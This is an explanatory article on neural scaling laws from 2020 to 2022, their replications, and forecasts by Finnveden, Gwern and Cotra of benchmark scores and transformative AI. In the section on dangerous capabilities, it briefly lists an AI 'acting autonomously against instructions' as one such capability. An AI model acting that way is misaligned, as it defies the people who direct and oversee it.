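# Neural scaling laws of 2020–2022 as evidence about future AI capability: the forecasters' and the academic readings

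## What the 2020 and 2022 scaling laws measured

Neural scaling laws are fitted equations that relate a language model's prediction error to the model's size, the amount of training text and the computation used to train it. Forecasters and alignment researchers (people who work on making AI systems pursue intended goals) have used these equations to estimate what later models would be able to do, and when. Many academic researchers read them as descriptions of how well a model predicts text, which they consider little evidence of what it can do.

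Both readings are based on two papers, one from OpenAI in 2020 and one from DeepMind in 2022. Both go beyond what the papers measured, and some of the papers' numbers have changed since publication.

### Loss, power laws and training compute

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It trains on a long run of text in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, billions in a large model) so that the model would have given a slightly higher probability to the tokens that actually came next.

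Cross-entropy loss, usually shortened to loss, measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats, and the loss is the average of these penalties. The penalty is 0.11 nats if that probability was 90%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% on the right token. Measuring loss does not involve setting the model tasks or grading its answers. Loss also depends on how developers split text into tokens, so losses from models with different token vocabularies are not strictly comparable.

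Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and calculating how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. The relation is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, which is much of its appeal to anyone who wants to extrapolate. In this field, a "scaling law" is a fitted equation that gives loss as a power of parameters, data or training compute.

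### The 2020 law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a wide range of transformers, the network design behind almost all large language models, on about 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens up to the full collection. Their law for loss against compute, when the developer chooses the best model size for each budget, is

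loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

where C is compute in petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations). Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The small exponent means steeply diminishing returns: halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a million.

Two further results made the law look useful for forecasting. Kaplan and colleagues could vary the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 and change the loss by only a few percent, so the loss seemed to depend mostly on scale. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, also fell with loss on the training distribution, and the gap between them stayed roughly constant. The improvement therefore carried over to kinds of text the models had not trained on, although the test was still text prediction.

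The trend held over eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in compute with no visible bend at the upper end, but Kaplan and colleagues did not expect it to last. Natural language is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero, yet their equation has loss falling toward zero as compute grows. It also conflicts with their equation for data. Their recommended recipe increases the data so slowly that, at some budget, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this would happen at around 10⁴ petaflop-days and 1.7 nats per token, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and expected their laws to fail there or earlier. They described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but within two years DeepMind's Gopher, a 2021 model, had nearly reached it, using 5.76 × 10²³ operations, or about 6,700 petaflop-days.

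The first caveat in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) is that the laws lack a theory, without which "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted". A straight line fitted to the data works well enough for interpolation, but applying it to GPT-3 required extrapolation. That model, which OpenAI released later in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in the fit. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason cross-entropy loss follows a power law as unclear.

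Kaplan and colleagues left open whether further falls in loss would improve performance on language tasks. They added that smooth progress in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability, an idea that later work on emergent abilities took up. They also suggested that the distance between a model's loss and the floor would be a better yardstick than the loss itself, because a small decrease in that distance could go with a marked improvement in quality. Forecasters can therefore cite the paper's suggestion that small reductions in loss may matter a great deal, while sceptics can point out that it leaves the effect on tasks unresolved.

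The acknowledgements list Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Ajeya Cotra, who that same year drafted one of the best-known forecasts of transformative AI (AI with an effect on society comparable to that of the industrial revolution). This shows only that they discussed the work or commented on drafts, but it means that people who would use the curves for forecasting were in contact from the start with the people who fitted them.

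### The 2022 revision

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. The compute-optimal split between size and data is the one that gives the lowest loss for the budget. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into size. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times the data. Developers largely followed this, and the biggest models of the next two years, at 175 to 530 billion parameters, were mostly trained on about 300 billion tokens each.

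Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reopened the question at DeepMind with more than 400 training runs, on models from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways. In one analysis they trained each size of model for several different durations and picked out the lowest loss reached at each level of compute. In another they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and located the bottom of the resulting valley in loss. The last was an equation fitted to all the final losses:

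loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which the predicted loss approaches but never falls below as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor.

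All three analyses suggested that model size and training data should grow in about equal proportion, so that with ten times the compute, each would be roughly three times larger. In practice, this means about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and Gopher on about one. The team also compared two models trained with 10²¹ operations each, one with 4.74 billion parameters, close to the 2020 recommendation, and one with 2.80 billion, close to their own. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

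The new advice changed how laboratories used their compute. It also led to revised estimates of when transformative AI might arrive, because large models needed far more data than forecasters had assumed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use of a model now often train a small one far beyond that ratio, because a small model is cheaper to run. Compute alone does not determine such a model's loss, so a forecaster needs both the parameter count (N) and the number of training tokens (D) to estimate the loss.

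### What the replications changed

The advice on model size and data has survived later checks better than the constants have. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, working at the research institute Epoch AI, recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of DeepMind's published graphs and fitted the equation again. The published constants matched the recovered points poorly, for two reasons. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by around 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, which DeepMind's researchers confirmed. The refitted equation is

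loss = 1.82 + 482.0 / N^0.3478 + 2085.4 / D^0.3658

The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at the scale of DeepMind's own test model, which conflicts with the other two analyses. The refit implies about 20, which removes the conflict, but it also leaves more uncertainty than the 2022 paper reported. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the published confidence interval for one exponent was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. At budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, their refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Others had meanwhile used the faulty numbers in their own work. Epoch AI's web post on the replication, *Chinchilla Scaling*, lists examples that include studies of running costs and carbon emissions and a widely read blog post, "chinchilla's wild implications".

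Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 papers to the training schedule, which in the earlier work was the same length for every model and made short runs look worse than they needed to. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) found a simpler cause. Kaplan and colleagues had left embedding parameters (the table that converts tokens into numbers) out of their counts. This omission is trivial in a model with many billions of parameters, but not in the tiny models they mostly trained. Pearce and Song took the refitted 2022 equation, counted parameters the 2020 way over the 2020 range of sizes, and obtained an exponent of 0.78 for the growth of optimal model size with compute. Kaplan and colleagues had reported 0.73, and the true large-scale value is near 0.50. Pearce and Song also trained five small models, which gave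 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings. The schedule made much less difference than the way parameters were counted.

This episode shows the risk of extrapolation. The 2020 fit was close to a straight line over the range the team tested, but extrapolating it beyond that range led to costly decisions because of a seemingly harmless bookkeeping choice. Hoffmann and colleagues also report slight curvature in their own data at high compute, which suggests that the best models may be even smaller than their fit predicts.

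Pearce and Song also explain why the two papers give such different rates of progress. Under the 2020 law, total loss falls by 11% for every tenfold increase in compute. If the equation includes an irreducible loss, only the loss above that floor shrinks, by about a third for each tenfold increase under the refitted constants. A large model's loss is already close to the floor, so at the size of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, ten times the compute would lower total loss by a little under 3%.

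*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original method in several ways and concluded that the guidance on model size and data holds. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 scaling-law papers, found that the form of the equation, the training setup and the curve-fitting method can change the conclusion, and that many papers leave out details needed for replication. These findings are compatible because the rule that model and data should grow equally tolerates some fitting error, while estimates of the exact height of the floor, or of the loss of a model a thousand times larger, are far more sensitive to it.

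### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind tested its advice by training a model, Chinchilla, with nominally the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Comparing the two models is useful because it shows a difference in loss alongside a difference in task scores, here on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Random guessing on MMLU scores 25%.

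| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from the 2022 equation | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Loss from the 2024 refit | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |

The 2022 equation attributes Chinchilla's gain over Gopher to its extra training text. For Gopher, the penalty is 0.05 nats for limited size and 0.25 for limited data. Chinchilla's smaller size raises the size penalty to 0.08, but the extra text lowers the data penalty to 0.16. The net gain is a little under 0.06 nats, or about 3% of the loss, and only about 0.03 nats with the refitted constants. On MMLU, Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher than Gopher.

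How small the change in loss looks depends on the baseline. If loss is measured from the floor, as Kaplan and colleagues had proposed, Chinchilla's is 19% lower than Gopher's under the original constants and 14% lower under the refit. But the floor is an estimate, and the refit moved it by 0.12 nats, about twice the largest estimate of the gap in loss between the two models.

These losses are calculated from the equations, but measured losses went the same way. On web text from the Pile, a public collection of documents, Chinchilla's error per byte was 3.5% lower than Gopher's, although Hoffmann and colleagues caution that a model with four times the training data may have seen more of the test text. Besides differing in size and amount of data, Chinchilla had a better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different token vocabulary and a different mix of sources.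 In a test on a much smaller model, the optimiser and a related change in numerical precision lowered the loss on their own. Some of the 7.6 points may therefore come from changes that the equation leaves out, and one training run of each model is not enough to separate the causes.

The average also hides variation between subjects. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four. It scored 86.3% on human sexuality, compared with Gopher's 67.2%, but 32.0% on college mathematics, compared with Gopher's 37.0%. Part of this variation is noise, because some subjects have only about a hundred questions. The two models produced toxic language at nearly the same rate in unprompted text.

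A forecaster can fairly point out that DeepMind used a loss curve to choose a model well above the scale of the fitted runs, and that the model, once trained, beat a rival four times its size on almost every task. A sceptic can reply that the equation predicts only loss. No one could have worked out from the 0.06-nat improvement in loss alone whether the gain on MMLU would be one point or fifteen, or which four subjects would get worse.

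### Three steps from compute to dangerous capability

The strongest claims about scaling concern dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks, helping to make biological weapons or acting autonomously against instructions. Predicting such capabilities from a loss curve requires three inferences.

1. The first step runs from compute to loss. It assumes that the fitted curve continues beyond the models behind it, and that developers train in roughly the way the fit describes.
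2. The second step runs from loss to task scores. It needs some stable relation between the average penalty per token and the share of questions a model answers correctly, and no such relation follows from the definition of loss.
3. The third step runs from task scores to dangerous capability. It assumes that success on a benchmark carries over to long and untidy work in the world, where there may be people trying to stop it.

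Almost all the evidence in the two papers bears on the first step. There is one comparison relevant to the second, between Gopher and Chinchilla, but the models differed in several ways. Neither team set out to test the third. A dated forecast also needs an estimate of how fast compute will grow, which can't be derived from a scaling law. The academic objection is mainly to the second and third steps, so a critic can accept the curves of 2020 and 2022 and still reject the forecasts drawn from them.

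## Forecasting benchmark scores from training loss

Late in 2020, Lukas Finnveden quantified the first two steps, from compute to loss and from loss to task scores. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write, he estimated how well much larger successors to GPT-3 would do on GPT-3's own benchmarks and what training them would cost. The post makes the strongest case for extrapolation because Finnveden stated his assumptions, estimated the cost and later compared his forecast with newer models twice.

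### From eight models to a price

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in eight sizes and tested each one few-shot, which means that the prompt included some worked examples of the task and the model had no other training for it. Finnveden used the scores in the 11 categories of OpenAI's paper, among them translation, question answering, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Raw scores are hard to compare, because guessing earns half the marks on a yes-or-no test and almost none on a translation. He therefore rescaled them:

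normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

If chance is 25% and the maximum is 95%, a raw score of 60% is rescaled to 50%. Finnveden chose the maximum by judgement, setting it about 5% above the human score where one existed, and he admitted that his guess for translation was somewhat arbitrary. He gave each category equal weight in the average. Arithmetic had ten benchmarks, more than twice the mean for a category, and the sudden rise in arithmetic scores in the largest models had made OpenAI's overall average seem to accelerate.

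Finnveden then plotted the scores against the logarithm of each model's loss. Because the scaling laws are straight lines on logarithmic axes, he could relabel the same axis in parameters, data or compute. He fitted a straight line and a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve, here running from 0 to 100% and steepest at 50%) to most of the categories. He expected the lines to be too optimistic above 90%, since progress usually slows near a maximum. The sigmoids were his median guess, and he thought that if they were wrong, they would be too pessimistic. The points were too few and too noisy to tell where an S-curve would start to bend.

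To convert a loss into compute, he had to choose between two laws from Kaplan and colleagues that conflict at large scale. He used the law for model size and data together, rather than the seemingly more natural compute law, because he doubted that the compute law would hold beyond the point where the two conflict, which he put at about a trillion parameters. Beyond that point, he assumed a single pass through the data. Under his version, reaching a lower loss with the least compute requires increasing the data with the 0.74 power of model size, so ten thousand times the compute goes with a model about 200 times as large. Other constants from the same paper made his compute estimates two to five times higher, and he treated that difference as the minimum uncertainty to allow for.

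### Why he used loss instead of size

Training loss reflects both model size and the amount of training data. OpenAI's graph plotted scores against size alone, which is simpler. However, OpenAI trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, so the small ones were trained on far more text per parameter than the largest and were better than their size alone would suggest. A trend fitted to size would therefore be too shallow and would understate what a larger model could do with enough data. Du et al. (2024), who studied emergent abilities, preferred loss to size for much the same reason, but added that how loss relates to task performance is not yet well understood.

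The method's crucial assumption, as Finnveden put it, is that loss is a good proxy for task performance in GPT-like models. A small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on little should get similar scores if their losses are equal. The method would fail if one kind did systematically better than the other at the same loss. Finnveden was happy to assume that neither did, because lower loss seemed to him an excellent predictor of task scores and he hoped that deviations on individual benchmarks would average out. The method does not require every task to improve at the same rate. Finnveden could not test the assumption with GPT-3's results, because all eight models were trained on the same amount of text, so a lower loss always meant a larger model.

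### Three orders of magnitude, or five to six

Most categories improved at similar rates along fairly straight lines, and the full-sized GPT-3 scored about as well as one would expect from the smaller models. The three exceptions were arithmetic, word scrambling (putting shuffled letters back in order) and ANLI, a test of whether a statement is consistent with a description. On arithmetic and word scrambling, the smaller models made no progress and then the larger ones improved very fast. People wrote ANLI's questions over three rounds, trying to fool a language model trained on the questions from earlier rounds, and only the largest GPT-3 had begun to beat chance. Finnveden left ANLI out of his extrapolations.

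He attributed the jumps in arithmetic and scrambling to the narrowness of those tasks, since a model that has learned the trick gets nearly every question right. He concluded that scaling alone was less likely to cause a big surprise across a wide range of tasks. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, blamed the way GPT-3 splits text into tokens, which hides individual digits and letters from the model. As evidence, he noted that adding commas to the numbers markedly improved its five-digit addition.

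Finnveden estimated that near-optimal scores would require at least 1,000 times more compute, costing around $1 billion at 2020 prices. He would have been somewhat surprised if a 100-fold increase were enough, but thought a 10,000-fold increase might be. He considered near-optimal scores more likely than not after a 100,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold increase, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. He thought better software, partly offset by data shortages, might reduce that cost by a factor of ten, and cheaper hardware over the next five to ten years might reduce it by another factor of ten.

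He thought a model with near-optimal scores would be more than good enough to automate many short tasks in customer service, personal assistance and research assistance, including some routine coding, but would probably not automate most economic activity. None of the benchmarks tests the limits of human ability, so even a perfect score would not be direct evidence of superhuman performance. He also doubted that any score would give much direct evidence of the ability to form long-term plans, understand particular people deeply or come up with new scientific ideas, although he did not rule out that scaling would improve these abilities too. His best guess was that a model that beat all the benchmarks would still be a lot worse than humans at many important tasks.

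Finnveden did not take the third step, inferring dangerous capability from task scores. To discuss human-level AI, he had to use Ajeya Cotra's draft report, which estimates the necessary model size from the human brain. Its median was close to his own figure for near-optimal scores.

### Checks against PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

When Google published PaLM in April 2022, Finnveden added its scores to the graph in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, keeping the sigmoids he had fitted to GPT-3. He extended the comparison to PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in May 2023, this time with curves fitted to GPT-3 and PaLM.

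| Model | Estimated compute relative to GPT-3 | Above trend | On trend | Below trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 times | SuperGLUE (a suite of eight language tests) | Common sense, reading comprehension | Passage completion, Winograd (pronouns), question answering |
| PaLM-2 | 12 to 45 times | Much as for PaLM | Much as for PaLM | Much as for PaLM |
| GPT-4 | 64 times | ARC (school science) | HellaSwag (everyday events) | WinoGrande (pronouns), DROP (reading with arithmetic) |

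The averages were on or near the trend each time. Finnveden gave little weight to PaLM's average because the way he combined the benchmarks was arbitrary. He also noted that two years of algorithmic progress should have put PaLM above a curve fitted to models from 2020, so he thought an average on the curve was more like a below-trend result. He said much the same about GPT-4, which he judged to be perhaps slightly below the trend.

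The inputs were also uncertain. Google had not reported PaLM's loss, so Finnveden calculated it from the model's size and data using the Kaplan law, which DeepMind's 2022 paper had just called into question. The size of PaLM-2 came from a press leak, and GPT-4's compute from an estimate by Epoch AI. A score on the trend line could mean that the loss estimate and the trend were both right, or that errors in the two had cancelled out. He had GPT-4 scores for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks, and all four were close to saturated. Even GPT-4 was less than two orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3, so these checks covered only the early part of a forecast that extended to five or six.

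In the 2023 update, Finnveden replaced the Kaplan law with DeepMind's equation. That alone brought the forecast forward, because models trained DeepMind's way reach a given loss with less compute. In reply to a reader, he said the new graph suggested that 90% of the maximum was about one order of magnitude away and 95% about three. Another reader objected that sigmoids extrapolate badly and recommended a curve made of several joined power laws. Finnveden doubted that such a curve could be fitted to such noisy points.

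### Gwern's argument that prediction requires understanding

Finnveden's forecast covered only existing tests. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern defended a much larger claim, which he calls the strong scaling hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger versions of it, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data.

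He traces how a model's loss, measured in bits per character, falls as the model learns, using figures he offers only as illustrations. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is lowers the loss to about 5 bits, learning which words exist to 3 or 4, and learning which words occur together to just under 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. After that, each improvement is smaller and harder to achieve. Always matching pronouns to names, instead of picking "he" or "she" at random, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits, although any human reader would notice the mistakes. Remembering ten sentences later that a character has died lowers it by much less than that.

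Gwern uses an estimate that people reach a loss of about 0.7 bits. He argues that the remaining gap between a good model and that figure must consist of the hard cases, where predicting the next word takes causal reasoning, logic or a grasp of what other people intend. He summarises this as "the last bits are deepest". He also explains why a model would learn such things instead of memorising. Memorising sums is easier than learning a method of addition, but no model can memorise all the arithmetic on the internet, so with enough data and training it learns the method.

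If this is right, diminishing returns in loss don't support scepticism about future capability, because gains in ability could grow even as reductions in loss shrink. Standard benchmarks would also be a poor guide to ability. Gwern thought that GPT-3's scores barely reflected how much more it could do than GPT-2, and Finnveden also suspected that they understated the improvement.

Before GPT-3, the argument had felt to Gwern too much like a magic trick. He thought it might be true of a perfect predictor but useless in practice, because learning logic might require more text than exists, or because a model might use up its capacity on facts and never learn to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind because it was over a hundred times the size of GPT-2, its loss still followed the curve, and it could pick up new tasks from examples in the prompt, which OpenAI had not designed it to do. Yet he admitted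 that he did not know which abilities a further fall in loss would bring, and he knew of nobody who did.

Gwern writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so GPT-3 reduced it by about a quarter. (Finnveden's graph shows a loss of 2.2 for a model of GPT-2's size.) The mistake exaggerates past progress but affects the projection less. Gwern's formula gives a loss of 1.24 for a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute, a further fall of 28%, slightly more than the corrected fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3. A more serious problem is that the formula has no irreducible loss. If the irreducible loss is anywhere near the 1.69 nats that Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated, though for a different token vocabulary, no amount of compute would reduce the loss to 1.24.

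The estimate of human prediction error is also uncertain. In a footnote, Gwern guesses that GPT-3 has about twice a person's prediction error and calculates, in what he calls an irresponsible extrapolation, that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. But if a token is three to four characters long, GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats is 0.6 to 0.8 bits per character, about the same as the human figure in his main text. The two estimates come from different kinds of text, which may explain the discrepancy. If it does not, a model can predict text as well as people do while reasoning much less well, and human-level loss is a poor indicator of human-level understanding.

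In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern reported that "the curves have not bent" and made predictions for the next two years. He has since added verdicts to many of them. He says his forecast that neural networks would take over the analysis of tabular data was largely true, and his forecast that scale alone would make image models resistant to inputs designed to fool them is unproven. He says his most important mistake was expecting the big technology companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT's success soon pushed them to do so. These predictions were mostly about products, companies and research fields, and he did not derive them from particular loss values. They are therefore evidence about his judgement of where scaling would succeed, and hardly test the relation between loss and ability.

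Others in the same online circles thought the argument was wrong. The post *larger language models may disappoint you* sets out the argument step by step and disputes it. It predicts that bigger models will more readily produce text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but won't be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't.

### An NLP researcher's objections

The most detailed criticism of Finnveden's forecast came from a commenter on the 2020 post who described themselves as a natural language processing (NLP) researcher, somewhat sceptical about scaling. The commenter expected benchmark scores to keep rising but disagreed with Finnveden about what a high score would mean.

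The researcher argued that human-level performance is a low bar on many benchmarks. The people who supply the reference answers often disagree about ambiguous questions, so the human score reflects that ambiguity as well as ability, and a model can match it by making plausible guesses. Above that score, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between models. T5, a Google model given extra training on the tasks, had already roughly matched the human score on SuperGLUE, and the researcher saw little sign that this had brought transformative AI closer. Finnveden answered that a model does not have to beat people on every question to matter. Computers were beating the best chess players in the 1990s, but a human working with a computer could still improve on the computer alone, so anyone who waited for machines to be better in every position would have recognized their importance at least 20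 years late.

The researcher also argued that models often solve a benchmark without acquiring the skill it was meant to test. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with their grammar marked up, models now make fewer errors than the annotators did, but nobody in the field would say that grammar is solved. Models with high scores on another test, MultiNLI, failed after five minutes of informal questioning. Finnveden thought this was less of a worry for GPT-3, which is given only a few examples of each task. A model trained on thousands of examples can exploit the quirks of a single benchmark, but a few-shot model has to rely on methods that work across many tasks, which seemed more likely to carry over to new ones.

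The researcher was not persuaded, because few-shot answers are still predictions of text. GPT-3 continues the prompt as if it were a passage from the internet, and the likeliest continuation may not be what the user wants. Finnveden replied that a perfect model of human writing could do whatever the writers could. The researcher objected that web text is not a record of people carrying out instructions, and that the rare, difficult situations may be too uncommon for a model to gain much by learning them. Gwern also holds that these hard cases contribute very little to loss, but concludes that the last small reductions are the valuable ones. The loss curve is consistent with both that conclusion and the researcher's, which is that training may never get to them.

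On economic value, the researcher doubted that anyone could reduce a journalist's work to pairs of inputs and outputs, since a journalist decides what is news, wins the trust of sources and answers for mistakes. Software that depends on a model's answers may also need them to be almost perfectly reliable. Finnveden thought that an error rate of 0.1 to 1% would be acceptable for many tasks, such as ordering cheap goods, but he fully agreed that GPT-3 with a million times more compute could not replace journalists, managers or engineers. He added that automating the simpler tasks on his list would not amount to transformative AI.

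They still disagreed about how hard benchmarks are compared with ordinary use, and neither had data on this. Finnveden guessed that 90% on most of these tests would correspond to at least 99% in everyday interactions, because the designers had picked difficult and ambiguous questions. The researcher replied that designers mostly pick tasks that are convenient to run and leave room for improvement, so the tasks are no harder than real work.

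By the end, Finnveden was making quite a modest claim. He wrote that success at any task is some evidence about success at others, and that if he learned dozens of benchmarks would be solved in 2022 rather than 2032, he would revise his view of how fast AI was progressing. That is hard to dispute, but it makes the scores a measure of general pace and leaves open which jobs AI could do, or which dangers it would pose, at a given score.

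## Estimating the arrival of transformative AI from loss laws

Finnveden could not use benchmark trends to date the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), because nobody knew what scores such a system would get. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used the human brain as a yardstick to estimate how much compute it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train one model that could transform the economy. She then estimated when a developer could afford that compute.

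### A brain-sized model

The main calculation is a product:

training compute = F × H × (K × P^0.8)

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much material as a person does in a second. P is the number of parameters, K is a constant, and the term in brackets is the number of training examples. H is the horizon length, roughly the number of subjective seconds of experience in each example.

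Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and assumed that an artificial network would need ten times as many. Networks of a given design use a fairly stable number of operations per parameter, so she could convert this speed into a size of about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. That is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3. She did not use the scaling law to predict a loss, only to convert the model's size into an amount of data, with an exponent of 0.8 that came largely from Kaplan and colleagues.

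Horizon length matters because feedback on some skills comes slowly. A language model's guess can be compared with the right answer after every token. A model learning to run a long project might have to work for months, using compute the whole time, before it was clear whether a small change to its parameters had made it better or worse. With 22 trillion examples, the report's median, training at a horizon of 32 seconds takes about 7 × 10³⁰ operations, and training at a horizon of a year takes a million times as many.

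Cotra thought any horizon from a second to several years was plausible. Her argument for long horizons was that a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading, yet it was still much less useful than a person in virtually every language-based job. Evolution refined human learning one generation at a time, so training a model to learn that well might take examples about as long as a generation. She estimated that even training a model to master unfamiliar video games within an hour would take 2 × 10²⁵ operations and cost about $200 million, which would explain why nobody had done it.

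There were also good reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can reward good intermediate steps without waiting for the final result, developers can chain short pieces of reasoning together, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. In one of Cotra's toy models, the average horizon falls from 4.4 years to 15 minutes when the share of training that can use the shortest tasks rises from 20% to 80%.

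She therefore used three ranges of horizon length, along with three cruder comparisons with biology. Epoch AI's 2022 summary, *Grokking Bioanchors*, lists the weights she gave them.

| Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized model, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Brain-sized model, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
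| Brain-sized model, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, very long horizon | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Computation in all nervous systems over evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The medians are Cotra's own, and Epoch AI's summary differs from them by a factor of ten for the shortest and longest horizons. The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every estimate is far too low.

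To turn compute requirements into dates, Cotra made assumptions about algorithms, prices and spending, none of which came from a loss curve. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

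### How Chinchilla moved two forecasts in opposite directions

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper raised the estimate of how much more data a larger model needs. A model 100 times larger needs about 30 times the data under Kaplan's exponent of 0.74, 40 times under Cotra's 0.8, and 100 times under Chinchilla's rule. Training compute is proportional to size times data, so the larger model needs about 3,000, 4,000 or 10,000 times as much compute, respectively.

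In April 2022, in the comments on *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, Finnveden calculated how this changed the compute requirement for Cotra's brain-sized model. He raised the exponent relating data to parameters to 1, and the data for a trillion-parameter model from a median of about 160 billion examples to the 21.2 trillion tokens that DeepMind recommended. The median compute requirement rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. Most of the increase came from the higher starting point, which adds a factor of about 130. The new exponent adds a factor of only about three between a trillion parameters and 3 × 10¹⁴. Cotra's report had assumed far too little data even for models not much bigger than those of 2022.

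Finnveden expected his own benchmark forecast to fall instead. He had not calculated by how much, so another commenter overlaid two of DeepMind's charts, extended the lines by hand and estimated that 10²⁵ operations would now achieve what had previously taken 10²⁷. With the brain-based estimate rising and the benchmark estimate falling, the gap between them would grow by roughly four orders of magnitude. The commenter added that this result would be a reason to distrust the benchmark method, since it would put superhuman scores only about one order of magnitude away.

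Nobody in the exchange disputed the 2.5 orders of magnitude, but Finnveden rejected the hundredfold saving. The lines on the graph used Kaplan's short-range recipe, whereas his forecast already assumed that data would have to grow faster at large scale, so it included part of the correction. He then tried to do the calculation properly but couldn't, because the losses in the two papers are different quantities. The teams used different text and different token vocabularies, and only DeepMind's equation includes a floor below which loss cannot fall. Finnveden knew how GPT-3's benchmark scores varied with its loss, but he couldn't infer from this a definite score for a given loss on DeepMind's scale, so the direction of the change was clear but not its size.

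The two forecasts diverged because Cotra held model size fixed and Finnveden held loss fixed. Chinchilla's recipe uses more data per parameter, which increases the compute needed to train a model of a given size, but it reduces the compute needed to reach any given loss.

One reader of Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) found the first result perverse, because discovering a better recipe should not delay anything when developers can still use the old one. Another answered that the result follows if the brain had roughly the best amount of training for its size. That is doubtful, because an animal cannot easily double its lifespan to gather more data. Brains may therefore be larger than they would need to be if data were easy to get, and a smaller model trained on more text might match them. A third reader replied that if evolution counts as training, the brain has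 had an enormous amount of data. The first reader's objection holds if ability depends on a model's loss and not on its size.

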